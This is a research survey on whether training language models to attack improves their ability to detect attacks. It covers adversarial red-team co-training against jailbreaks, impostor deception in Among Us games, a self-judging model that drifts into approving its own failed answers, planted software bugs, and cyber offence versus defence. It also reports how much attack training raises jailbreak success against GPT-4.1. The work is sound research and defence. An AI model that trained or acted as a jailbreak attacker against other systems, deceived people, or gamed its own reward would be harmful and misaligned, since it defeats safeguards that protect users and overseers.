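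But separate weights probably explain only part of the difference. Without averaged weights, AdvGame still had a separate attacker and defender, yet it did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam led by only two points on HarmBench and five on DAN, though by 19 on WildJailbreak. That version also uses different rewards from Self-RedTeam, so even this smaller advantage can't be credited to separate weights alone. With Llama 3.1, Self-RedTeam did better than the full AdvGame system on DAN, where attacks succeeded 32.3% of the time against Self-RedTeam and 42.0% against AdvGame.

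The row with the fixed attacker shows that the defender gets most of the benefit without facing an opponent that improves. This attacker learned to write prompts in the right format but got no training in making them succeed. On WildJailbreak, attack success fell by 53 points with the fixed attacker and by 61 with the one that kept learning. On HarmBench, training against the fixed attacker produced nearly all of the improvement.

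Training the attacker helped, especially on WildJailbreak, where it halved the remaining attack success rate. The GREATER and AEGIS detectors also did better when trained against attackers that adapted. But the published comparison doesn't report how often the version with the fixed attacker refused innocent prompts, so some of that version's disadvantage could come from a difference in threshold.

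The defenders also faced automated attacks that AdvGame had not used in training and that adapt to the model under test. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, repeatedly rewrite a prompt in ordinary language. PAIR succeeded on 37.2% of harmful requests against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame, while TAP succeeded on 40.3% and 10.0%, respectively. A third method, GCG, produces unreadable strings of characters, and it succeeded slightly less often against Self-RedTeam (23.4%) than against AdvGame (25.3%). AdvGame had trained only on attacks in readable text, and its robustness carried over much better to new methods of writing readable attacks than to unreadable ones.

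### GPT-Red and other separate attackers

In OpenAI's GPT-Red, the attacker and defenders also learn together without sharing weights. Wallace and colleagues start with models already trained to reason at length, then train the attacker alongside a varied group of defenders. They used a single defender in preliminary runs, then switched to several, which makes it harder for the attacker to rely on one model's particular weaknesses.

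They compared three attackers. The first was a frozen model following written instructions. The second was also frozen, but it could tailor attacks to the current defender by trying them out and revising them before settling on one. The third kept training alongside the defenders. Since the defenders still became most robust against the third attacker, what it learned over many rounds must have added something beyond tailoring attacks to the current defender.

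The benefit must have come from training on better attacks, not from shared weights, because no defender included GPT-Red's weights.

AdvGRPO, described in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), also gives each role its own adapter. Training alternates between the roles every ten steps, and half of each defender batch is innocent requests. The defender's reward weights safety and helpfulness equally, so refusing every request is a poor strategy.

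Its developers stop training the defender when the attacker's reward levels off. In their experience, neither role improves after that, and the defender may start to overfit to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. Co-training can therefore run out of useful attacks, so more of it doesn't always produce a better defender. A GAN's discriminator can similarly end up training on a narrow range of fakes.

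### The judge that never trains

None of these experiments measured whether the trained models had become better at labelling attacks. Self-RedTeam used WildGuard for the labelling, and AdvGame used larger general-purpose language models. La Malfa and colleagues used separate, frozen copies of the Qwen and Gemma models they were training. DeepSeek-V2-Lite judged so poorly that they replaced it with Qwen as the judge. It could still play both attacker and defender, which suggests that a model can take part in this kind of training without being a competent judge of the results.

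A good defender may still learn to recognise attacks without ever reporting them. Paulus and colleagues point out that their defender sees only the rewritten prompt, not the seed or its label, so it has to infer whether the request is harmful. Refusals are a visible sign of that inference, so they can be used to calculate d'. But they measure recognition imperfectly, because a model may recognise an attack and answer safely without refusing, or refuse an unfamiliar request without recognising any attack.

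A defender's private reasoning also gives some evidence of what it recognises. In one published example from Self-RedTeam, the attacker asks for a phishing scheme aimed at people who have lost their jobs. The defender's reasoning correctly identifies the supposed job offer as a likely scam. But WildGuard judges only the final answer, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is right.

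The labelling test suggested earlier for GPT-Red would also work well here, because Liu and colleagues have already trained attacker-only, defender-only and self-play versions of the same Llama model. If the attacker-only version labelled prompts better than the original model, that would be the first direct evidence from these systems that learning to attack improves detection.

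## Whether practice at producing improves judging in the same model

Self-RedTeam used a separate classifier to label attacks, so it couldn't show whether practice at attacking makes a model better at labelling them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the equivalent question in mathematics. They trained identical copies of a language model either to solve problems or to judge solutions, then measured how well each copy judged. On average across three model sizes, practice at solving made no difference to how well the models judged.

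### Solving problems and judging solutions

The researchers used three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and trained each copy for 1,000 steps on the same set of maths problems.

A copy that is learning to solve writes eight solutions to each problem, and a simple program checks each final answer against the known one. Correct answers earn a reward. Training then compares each solution with the rest of its group:

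advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight solutions are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct solutions more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable, without requiring the copy to identify which are correct.

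A copy that is learning to judge also writes solutions but gets no reward for them. The program labels each solution right or wrong, and the copy gets a reward for each verdict that matches the label. Half the solutions in each batch are wrong, so always answering "correct" is a poor strategy. The researchers also drop any problem on which every attempt failed, since it is probably too hard for the model to learn from.

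In the judging test, both copies assessed solutions written by another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with the change from the original model in brackets.

| Parameters | Original model | After practice at solving | After practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58% | 45.95% (+0.37) | 62.31% (+16.73) |
| 3 billion | 59.82% | 55.19% (−4.63) | 65.69% (+5.87) |
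| 7 billion | 64.46% | 68.84% (+4.38) | 69.50% (+5.04) |

Practice at solving changed judging accuracy by an average of 0.04 points, compared with 9.2 points for practice at judging. But the results differed a lot across the three models, and in the largest, practice at solving helped almost as much as practice at judging. Chen and colleagues conclude that better solving doesn't bring a matching improvement in judging, which fits the two smaller models better than the largest. The skill may transfer more in larger models, or swings of four or five points may be partly noise. Repeated training runs would help to tell which.

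Another reason the smallest model is weak evidence is that practice at solving problems barely improved its solving. On MATH500, a standard set of math problems, a majority vote over its answers was right 52.2% of the time before training and 54.2% after, so there was little improvement that could have carried over to judging.

Accuracy can also rise because a model changes how readily it answers yes, even if it gets no better at telling the two cases apart. The smallest model began below 50% on a yes-or-no question, so it may have favoured the less common answer. Correcting that bias could account for some of its 16.7-point gain.

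In another test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked each model to continue the solution instead of giving a verdict. To reach the right answer, a model had to notice the mistake and recover. The model trained to judge did this much more often than the original model, while the one trained to solve did only slightly better than the original. The advantage of judging practice therefore doesn't come only from familiarity with yes-or-no questions.

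### Judging practice improved solving

Skill transferred better from judging to solving than from solving to judging. Over six sets of maths problems, the models trained only to judge solved about as many as those trained to solve: 21.7% against 20.2% at the smallest size, 29.5% against 28.5% at the middle size and 38.4% against 38.9% at the largest. They also wrote shorter solutions. The largest model trained to judge used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem, about a quarter as many as its counterpart trained to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that it detected its errors sooner and did less unproductive checking.

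Learning to judge also made a model better at producing in the hidden-impostor experiment, where extra training at identifying the impostor improved the model's own messages.

Alternating between the two kinds of practice worked better still, raising average solving accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. Combining them within every training step was less reliable. The largest model reached 37.2% that way, below the 38.9% it reached with solving practice alone.

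These scores for combined training measure how well the model solves problems. Someone building a detector would want to know whether a model that practises both solving and judging becomes a better judge than one that only practises judging. Chen and colleagues' judging test shows how practice at solving affects judging by itself, but not what it adds to training on labelled examples.

A model solving maths problems is rewarded for being right, while an attacker is rewarded for getting past a target, so practice at attacking could improve judging more or less than practice at maths does. The maths result is a good reason not to assume that attack practice improves judging, but it can't replace the same experiment with attacks.

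### Ratings for deceiving and detecting

The closest evidence on deception comes from games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play a text version of the video game *Among Us*. Five crewmates try to finish tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without getting caught. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The models received only the rules, with no examples of how to deceive.

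Over 2,054 games, each model earned one rating as an impostor, called deception Elo, and another as a crewmate, called detection Elo. Elo is the system that ranks chess players. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

where R_i is the impostor's rating and R_c is the average rating of the crewmates. After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates who average 1,500 has an expected chance of 64%. It gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it doesn't. Crewmates' ratings change in a similar way.

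Models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others but about the same detection ratings as smaller and older models. Newer models were also better impostors but not better crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI favours deception over detection.

This result doesn't show that practice at deceiving fails to help detection, because nobody had trained these models to deceive. Their reinforcement learning rewarded success at other tasks, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso list training for deception as future work. The result is also a correlation across already trained models that differ in size, training data and developer.

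The ratings measure detection and deception only indirectly. Crewmates can win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, so a model can earn a high detection rating by working efficiently. Impostors can win by surviving until the game's 50-step limit, which means a model that kills quietly can earn a high deception rating.

Team size also makes detection ratings look more alike than deception ratings. If a team is as strong as the average of its members, replacing one of five crewmates with a model rated 100 points higher makes the crew 20 points stronger, but the same replacement makes a pair of impostors 50 points stronger. The games mixed models at random, so differences in detection skill would have had less effect on who won. This could partly explain why the detection ratings are flat, even if the models differed as much in detection as in deception.

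A simple classifier that read the internal activity of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, during play had an AUROC of 0.99 for detecting deception, although it was trained on examples from outside the game. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso caution that such classifiers might be responding to words associated with each role. Even if the classifier was detecting deception, it needed labelled examples to learn from, and a crewmate has no access to an impostor's internal activity.

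### What the players believed

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured deception and detection more directly. In AmongUs-X, a modified version of the game, each player states how likely every other player is to be an impostor, before and after each discussion. The detection score is

1 − average of (stated probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a crewmate. An impostor's deception score is the crewmates' average suspicion of it before the discussion minus their average suspicion afterwards. If suspicion rises from 30% to 40%, the score is −0.10.

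Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models. In 1,920 of the games, a single model played both the crewmates and the impostors. In the rest, one model played all the crewmates and another played the impostors.

In the games between different models, a model's win rate as a crewmate correlated strongly with its detection score (0.81). Its win rate as an impostor correlated only weakly with its deception score (0.22, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.42), and more strongly with a measure that combines kills and survival (0.47). The high deception ratings in the 2025 study may therefore reflect skill at killing and surviving more than skill at lying.

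The support for detection ratings doesn't carry over as well, because all the crewmates in a Mirakhor game were the same model, and a mixed crew's results are weaker evidence about each member. The correlation also fell to between 0.44 and 0.48 under two other rating methods.

In games where a model played against itself, every model had a negative deception score, from −0.005 to −0.167. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won without deceiving anyone. The score can't quite support that, because it covers the whole discussion, including accurate testimony from crewmates. Suspicion of a skilled liar might still rise, but by less than if the liar had stayed silent. Comparing impostors who speak with impostors who stay silent would separate the effect of the lies from the effect of the testimony.

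The program also limited what impostors could do. It gave them an alibi and three possible lies, and rejected statements that revealed their role. This helped models that lie poorly, but it may have hidden differences in how well models can invent their own lies.

Mirakhor reports that larger models are better at detection but not at deception, which is almost the opposite of the 2025 finding. Open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had an average detection score of 0.80, and those with 26 to 70 billion averaged 0.83. Mirakhor also tested three models with and without extended reasoning, which is a closer comparison than one between different companies' products.

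| Model playing against itself | Detection score, without → with reasoning | Deception score, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.818 → 0.851 | −0.034 → −0.116 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.845 → 0.856 | −0.078 → −0.123 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.809 → 0.822 | −0.037 → −0.056 |

Reasoning was associated with better detection and worse deception in all three. But each model faced copies of itself, so an impostor that reasoned also faced crewmates that reasoned. The same problem affects the negative correlation (−0.75) between detection and deception scores across the 21 models. A good detector has to deceive other good detectors, which lowers its deception score whether or not the two skills conflict.

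The models' detection scores beat a simple guess in games with one impostor but not in games with two, so Mirakhor's description of detection as "solved" is too generous. In games with four crewmates and one impostor, about 23% of the players being judged were impostors. A crewmate that gave everyone a 23% probability of being an impostor would score about 0.82, and the models averaged 0.87. With two impostors, the share was 37%. Giving everyone 37% would score about 0.77, and the models averaged 0.75.

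Mirakhor also reports that the stated probabilities were almost perfectly accurate on average in games between different models. But the supporting table lists the share of impostors as 2% to 6%, while impostors make up at least 20% of the living players a crewmate has to judge. Those figures therefore can't be used to confirm that the stated probabilities are reliable.

Neither study trained a model to deceive and then tested it as a crewmate, so they don't establish whether better deceivers are better or worse detectors.

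### Recognising facts that a model cannot produce

*The Generative AI Paradox* found that models did better relative to people at producing than at judging. It proposed that a model's ability to produce, unlike a person's, may not depend on a matching ability to understand. The results varied between tasks and between text and images, and they don't show how practice at producing changes a model's judgement.

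For facts, the gap is reversed. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, by training them on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. They then asked the models either to supply the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was right.

The models could recognise the right answer before they could produce it, so a model doesn't need to be able to produce something before it can judge it. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

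This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' description of models as weak at checking their own answers. A model can be better at checking than at producing even if practice at producing doesn't improve its checking. Davidson and colleagues measured which ability appeared first, while Chen and colleagues measured how practice at one affected the other.

The experiment with invented facts does show one way that learning to write can help with judging. The models were trained only to predict the next word of each sentence, as Grover was with news, and they learned enough about the facts to check statements they had never seen. They learned this from the content of the text, not from a reward for producing it successfully. Grover's success as a detector is consistent with this.

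Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on new sentences that changed the answer to each fact. The models gave the new answers instead of the old ones, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both. The new sentences did not mark the old answers as wrong. Likewise, a model that never sees attacks labelled could learn to write them without learning what to reject.

The gap between producing and judging answers also appears in large commercial models. GPT-5.4 gave the correct score about 50% of the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones when asked to check a proposed score. More reasoning didn't close the gap.

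How useful such a checker is depends on how common errors are. Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy that a checker could get by always giving the more common verdict:

useful accuracy = (1 − a) × correct answers accepted + a × wrong answers rejected − max(a, 1 − a)

where a is the share of proposed answers that are wrong and the next two quantities are rates. If half are wrong, GPT-5.4's useful accuracy is 0.84 − 0.50 = 0.34. If only a tenth are wrong, it is 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.09, so accepting every answer would be more accurate.

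Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from a computational one, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it, and an aesthetic one, where a reader can recognise great writing without being able to produce it. Attacks don't fit any of these well. Someone who writes a fake hotel review knows it is fake, while the reader has to infer this from text written to hide the evidence. Detection can therefore be harder than production, and results from facts or mathematics may not apply to attacks.

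### A judge with the producer's blind spots

When a model judges its own work, the biases that caused its mistakes can also affect its judgments. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere studied this problem in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained a model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The model also judged its own answers, one requirement at a time. An answer that it judged to meet two of the three requirements earned two-thirds of the full reward.

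Without safeguards, this made the model worse. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a test whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge drifts towards approving every answer.

One of two proposed causes is that the judge starts with the same biases as the writer. The model may be most overconfident about the answers it produces most easily, so it tends to approve the mistakes it is most likely to make. A judge that does well on a standard test can still fail here, because it has to be accurate on the model's own output.

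The other cause is that training can raise the reward by changing the judge instead of the answers. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, and its judge approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. The average reward is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

If the model learns to write good answers 70% of the time, the reward rises to 0.72. It also rises to 0.72 if the answers stay the same but the judge approves 45% of the bad ones. When the same weights write and judge the answers, the reward does not favour writing better answers over approving more bad ones.

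A further experiment comes closer to isolating the shared biases. Dash and colleagues used the original model as the judge while its copy trained. The copy's IFEval score stayed almost unchanged at 73.8%, but reached 82.4% and 84.0% with two larger outside models as judges. This fits the idea that a judge can't correct mistakes it shares, but the outside judges were also more capable. A judge of equal ability from an unrelated family would be a better control.

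This suggests a risk in building a detector from an attacker's weights, because the attacks the model writes most readily may also be the ones it treats as most ordinary. That may not matter for recognising the model's own writing, since a detector can learn to treat familiarity as a sign of authorship. But a detector that has to decide whether a request is harmful may misclassify a familiar attack as harmless. None of these studies tested whether this happens with attacks.

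Dash and colleagues stabilised training by adding examples with known labels, recent answers that the judge had labelled confidently, and a penalty for approving requirements in answers that had failed overall. The labelled examples and the penalty gave 75.6% at the best setting they tried. Adding the recent answers and more votes per judgement raised this to 77.0% after 100 steps in the best version.

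Chen and colleagues' models also judged their own solutions, but this problem didn't arise because a program with access to the answers decided whether each verdict was right. Approving everything would have earned a reward only half the time. Self-RedTeam's fixed judge gives similar protection, since neither role can make it more lenient.

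## Software: planting bugs, finding bugs and noticing intruders

In computer security, "defence" covers two jobs that have little in common. One is finding weaknesses in a program, such as a missing check that lets a stranger read private data. Attackers have to find a weakness before they can use it, and defenders before they can fix it, so skill at this helps both. The other job is noticing that an intruder is already inside a network. Defenders do this by searching logs, which record logins, file accesses and running programs, for a few suspicious events among a huge number of ordinary ones. Attackers have little reason to learn what ordinary activity looks like in those logs.

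Training a model to attack could plausibly help it find weaknesses, since finding them is part of attacking. It is much less obvious why this training would help the model notice intruders.

### BugLab's selector and detector

Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, introduced BugLab because labelled examples of real bugs are scarce. It co-trains two networks that have the same design but separate weights. The selector makes one small change to a Python function, such as using the wrong variable or swapping two arguments. The detector then has to locate the bug and undo it, or report that there is none. The objective is

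min over detectors, max over selectors: E[−log p(correct repair)]

where p is the probability the detector gives to the correct repair. Suppose a function could contain three different bugs, and the detector gives the right repair a probability of 90% for one, 60% for another and 10% for the last. Its losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 2.30. Choosing bugs at random gives an average loss of 0.97, while a well-trained selector inserts the bug with the loss of 2.30. The detector therefore spends its training on bugs it would otherwise miss.

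As a good control, the researchers trained the same detector on a steady supply of randomly inserted bugs. They tested both versions on random bugs and on 2,374 real ones from the histories of public Python projects. Each table cell gives the result for a graph network, then for a transformer (the design behind language models).

| Test | Trained on random bugs | Trained with BugLab's selector |
|---|---|---|
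| Random bugs located and repaired | 69.4%, 63.9% | 69.6%, 64.0% |
| Real bugs located and repaired | 21.2%, 20.6% | 24.2%, 24.0% |
| Corrected code recognised as bug-free | 47.5%, 52.5% | 32.9%, 28.6% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.108, 0.117 | 0.160, 0.140 |

The selector added about three points on real bugs and almost nothing on random ones. It also increased false alarms, with the detectors reporting a bug in about seven out of ten corrected functions, up from about half. The measure in the last row, which doesn't depend on a threshold, also improved, so the detectors got better at separating buggy code from clean code in addition to reporting bugs more often.

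When the researchers ran their best detector on popular Python packages and checked 1,000 of its warnings, they found 19 previously unknown bugs. The other 98% were false alarms. One likely cause is that the selector sometimes made changes that didn't affect the program's behaviour, but these were still labelled as bugs in training. Mislabelled examples caused similar problems for the Apple guard classifier.

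### Self-play systems that measure repair

More recent systems use language models to plant bugs, mostly to train other models, or the same one, to repair software. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single model with 32 billion parameters in both roles. As the planter, it breaks a working project and weakens the tests that would have revealed the damage. As the repairer, it sees what the original tests required and has to make them pass again. If a share s of the repair attempts succeed, the planter's reward is

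reward = 1 − 1.8s

except that a bug nobody fixes, or everybody fixes, earns −0.8. A bug that one attempt in four fixes earns 0.55, while one that three in four fix earns −0.35.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. But a version trained only to plant bugs became worse at repairing them, which doesn't support the idea that practice at causing damage teaches a model to undo it. Self-RedTeam's safety results lack this attacker-only comparison, though the one here measures repair instead of safe answers. A version trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier self-play also did worse than full self-play, which the researchers attribute to its unchanging supply of bugs. Rewarding planted bugs for their difficulty gave almost the same results as rewarding any valid bug.

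In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) compared using the same weights to plant and repair bugs with using separate weights. In plain self-play, the model repaired 20.9% of test bugs with shared weights and 19.6% with separate weights. With an improved training method, the figures were 35.5% and 34.8%. These differences are too small to mean much, especially as plain self-play with shared weights scored 29.1% rather than 20.9% in the paper's main experiment. Planting bugs with the repairer's own weights therefore seems to add little beyond supplying bugs to practise on.

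The realism of the bugs mattered more. In plain self-play, the planter increasingly planted bugs that were hard to fix but unlike the ones people and language models write. Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs, rewarded the planter for producing similar ones and added the reference bugs to the repairer's training. With both changes, the repair rate rose from 29.1% to 36.1%. Either change alone gave less than 31%, and the untrained model's rate was 25.8%.

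None of this work measures detection. Choi and colleagues' repairer is given the output of the failed tests, which shows that the program has a bug. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It used separate models to plant and repair bugs, and added a stronger model as a teacher. Its repairer improved from 27.7% to 31.7% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 29.1% for self-play without a teacher. Tests like these don't penalize a repairer for treating every program as if it had a bug.

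### Detecting deliberately hidden weaknesses

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) did measure detection. The attacker edits a real application to add a useful feature and a hidden weakness of a known type. Automatic checks confirm that the application still works and that the weakness is real. The detector reviews the edit and decides whether it is safe. The attacker also writes harmless edits of similar size, so the detector can't succeed by recognising machine-written code, as some fake-review detectors did with machine-written text.

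The full method trains four attackers and four detectors against each other, and regularly replaces the weakest with variants of the stronger ones. Each is a small adapter on the same frozen model, so the detectors' weights are never trained on attacking. The table gives balanced accuracy on four applications not used in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless edits passed, so guessing scores 50%.

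| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 55.9% |
| Supervised training on security examples | 59.3% |
| Trained against frozen attackers | 60.8% |
| One attacker and one detector, co-trained | 61.4% |
| Ensemble of four, without co-training | 62.2% |
| Full method | 64.8% |

Pahwa and colleagues report that the detector caught more weaknesses and passed more harmless edits, so a threshold shift can't explain the improvement. The detector scored four points higher when trained against attackers that kept learning than against frozen ones. But a single attacker and detector trained together did slightly worse than the ensemble with no co-training, so an adapting opponent wasn't enough by itself. The researchers found that a single pair tends to settle on one strategy, and then both sides stop learning. Several competing attackers supply more varied examples.

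The method also helped a larger model search the entire code of real projects. Out of 172 known vulnerabilities, the model found 7 before training, 10 after supervised training, and 23 after co-training on a wider set of applications.

The detector would still be hard to use in practice. On the unfamiliar applications, it caught 53% of weaknesses with a 10% false-positive rate. If one edit in a hundred contained a weakness, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct.

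### The same models as attackers and investigators

Evaluations of intrusion work mostly test existing models, without training any of them to attack. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) scored the same models on two public tests. Cybench has 39 offensive puzzles, each solved by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. BOTS v1 has 31 scored questions about two recorded intrusions at a fictional company, which the models answer by searching its logs. The last column shows how many points models earned from the question alone.

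| Model | Offensive puzzles | Intrusion questions | Intrusion questions, no logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.1% | 75.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 88.4% | 14.6% |

The best attacker was not the best investigator, and GPT-5.4 Mini investigated fairly well despite solving few puzzles (on a smaller budget than the others). Fable scored zero on the puzzles because it refused to attempt any. The published puzzle and investigation scores of the other 15 models correlate at about 0.66, using the later runs of the GPT-5.6 models. Without the two weakest models, the correlation falls to about 0.36. General ability could explain much of the relationship.

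Extra spending helped DeepSeek v4 Flash more on the offensive test than on the intrusion questions. Raising the budget per puzzle from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its offensive score from 76.1% to 86.4%, but raising its budget on the intrusion questions from $2.10 to $4.20 added less than a point. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that investigation depends more on choosing the right searches than on the amount of reasoning.

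The high scores on intrusion questions may overstate how well the models detect intrusions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 earned at least half the points without seeing any logs, probably in part because the dataset is old and public. The questions also tell the model that an intrusion has happened, so they test its skill at investigating one, which is easier than noticing one.

In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave models the harder task of hunting for attacks in raw Windows logs without guiding questions, and concluded that current models were poorly suited to it. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a test of this kind by the security company Simbian, with 11 leading models and more than 880 runs. No model found more than half of the malicious activity in every category of attack, which was the requirement for passing. The pass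 mark did not take false alarms into account, so passing would not have shown that a model was ready for use.

In a statement published by SecurityBrief, Simbian says that models that do well at attack struggle at defence because defenders have to reason from noisy, partial evidence. Simbian has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it sells defensive software and says that its own additions bring accuracy to 95%.

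### Why offence is easier to grade

Practitioners at the Black Hat USA conference in 2026 offered another explanation for why models are better at offence. An attack is easy to grade, because the model either returns the hidden flag or doesn't, so developers can train models on many attacks with automatic rewards. Grading an investigation means judging whether the defender found the right events, put them in the right order and suggested a sensible remedy. People usually have to do this, so models get much less training on defence.

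If this is right, it is some evidence against the everyday claim. Models have had plenty of practice at offence, and if that skill carried over easily to noticing intruders, they should not need so much separate training in defence. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared otherwise identical models with different amounts of offensive training. The gap also varies by test, and Opus 4.8 scored higher on the intrusion questions than on the offensive puzzles.

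The argument fits the research on code well. A program can check whether a planted weakness is real, and Pahwa and colleagues used such checks to reward both attackers and detectors. Confirming that code is safe is harder, because each check covers only one type of weakness.

Some investigative work can be graded automatically too. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) links related events in security logs into a graph, then uses it to generate questions in which the model must find one event given another. The graph already contains the correct answer, so no person has to grade the response. The best model at the time scored 0.606 out of 1.

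The Black Hat speakers proposed grading an AI defender against a record of what an AI attacker actually did. The attacker breaks into a practice network while software records its actions, and the defender sees only the logs. They reported that as the defender rewrote its own instructions and tools over six rounds, its score on held-out attacks rose from 54% to 72%. The attacker supplies labelled data here, as attackers did for many of the image and spam detectors. The score covers attacks that really happened, so measuring false alarms would require a further test on networks with no intruder.

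### The argument that defenders must learn to attack

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that AI removes a protection many organisations unknowingly rely on. Skilled attackers used to be too scarce to study every small company's software, but an AI agent can try thousands of targets cheaply and make a profit even if most attempts fail. Safety training and usage rules won't stop criminals who run their own models, so the researchers want defenders to build offensive agents first and use them to predict which weaknesses attackers will exploit.

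Offensive agents are useful for finding weaknesses even if they can't recognise someone else exploiting them. An agent that breaks into a copy of a company's system shows the owner a weakness to fix. It also helps the owner decide what to fix first, since a weakness that an agent can exploit is more urgent than one that only looks suspicious.

The argument is much weaker for intrusion detection. Zhuo and colleagues mention log monitoring mainly as a defence that works best against familiar attacks and that adaptive AI attackers may evade. Their table of security benchmarks includes tests of attacking, finding weaknesses and fixing them, but none of noticing an intruder. *DefenderBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing security agents, has separate tasks for network intrusion, detecting malicious content and finding vulnerable code, which makes it easier to see whether a model good at one is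 also good at the others.

Zhuo and colleagues also propose keeping offensive agents inside monitored test environments and passing what they learn to separate agents that can only defend. This would limit misuse, but it assumes that a defender can benefit from an attacker's findings without having the attacker's skills. The results from code are consistent with that assumption, since Pahwa and colleagues' detectors improved without being trained to attack. The assumption is untested for intrusions. A direct test would be to train defenders on logs of an offensive agent's attacks, then compare how well they and a copy of that agent distinguish new intruders from ordinary activity.

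## What attack training adds to misuse

Keeping an offensive agent in a monitored test environment limits the danger only while the agent stays there. Its weights might leak, or someone else might repeat the training on an open model. The added danger is the difference between what the attack-trained model and its starting model can do. Several research groups have measured this difference.

### How much attack success rises

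In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Microsoft researchers trained small open Qwen models to get harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The trained and untrained attackers received the same written instructions, and a separate classifier judged GPT-4.1's answers. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, whose requests were not in the attackers' training data.

| Attacker | Untrained | Refusals removed | After attack training |
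|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, up to five turns | 37.0% | – | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one turn | 33.0% | 25.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, up to five turns | 60.0% | 55.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one turn, with reasoning | 0.5% | – | 71.0% |

Attack training added between 31 and 71 percentage points. Removing refusals added nothing for the one model where the table allows a comparison. The untrained version of that model already wrote attacks when told to, so it was limited more by ability than by refusals.

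Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, seem to have found the opposite, because they got effective attackers without any attack training. They fine-tuned 22 open models on close to 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, then had each one follow published attack procedures. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at a request and needed only one to succeed. The average success rate rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

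Success against a particular target depended on the gap between the two models' scores. The median trend was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. If both models score 60%, the predicted success rate is 31%. If the target scores 80% and the attacker 60%, it falls to 8%. With the scores reversed, it rises to 71%. Individual targets differ, and four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores would suggest.

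This helps reconcile the two studies. Microsoft's small attackers faced a more capable target, and the formula predicts that an attacker without special training will do badly in that case. After attack training, a model with 7 billion parameters still beat GPT-4.1 most of the time. Panfilov and colleagues had warned that their formula might not account for a weak model trained to be a strong attacker. Attack training therefore adds most for someone who has only a small model, since someone with a very capable open model may need only to remove its refusals.

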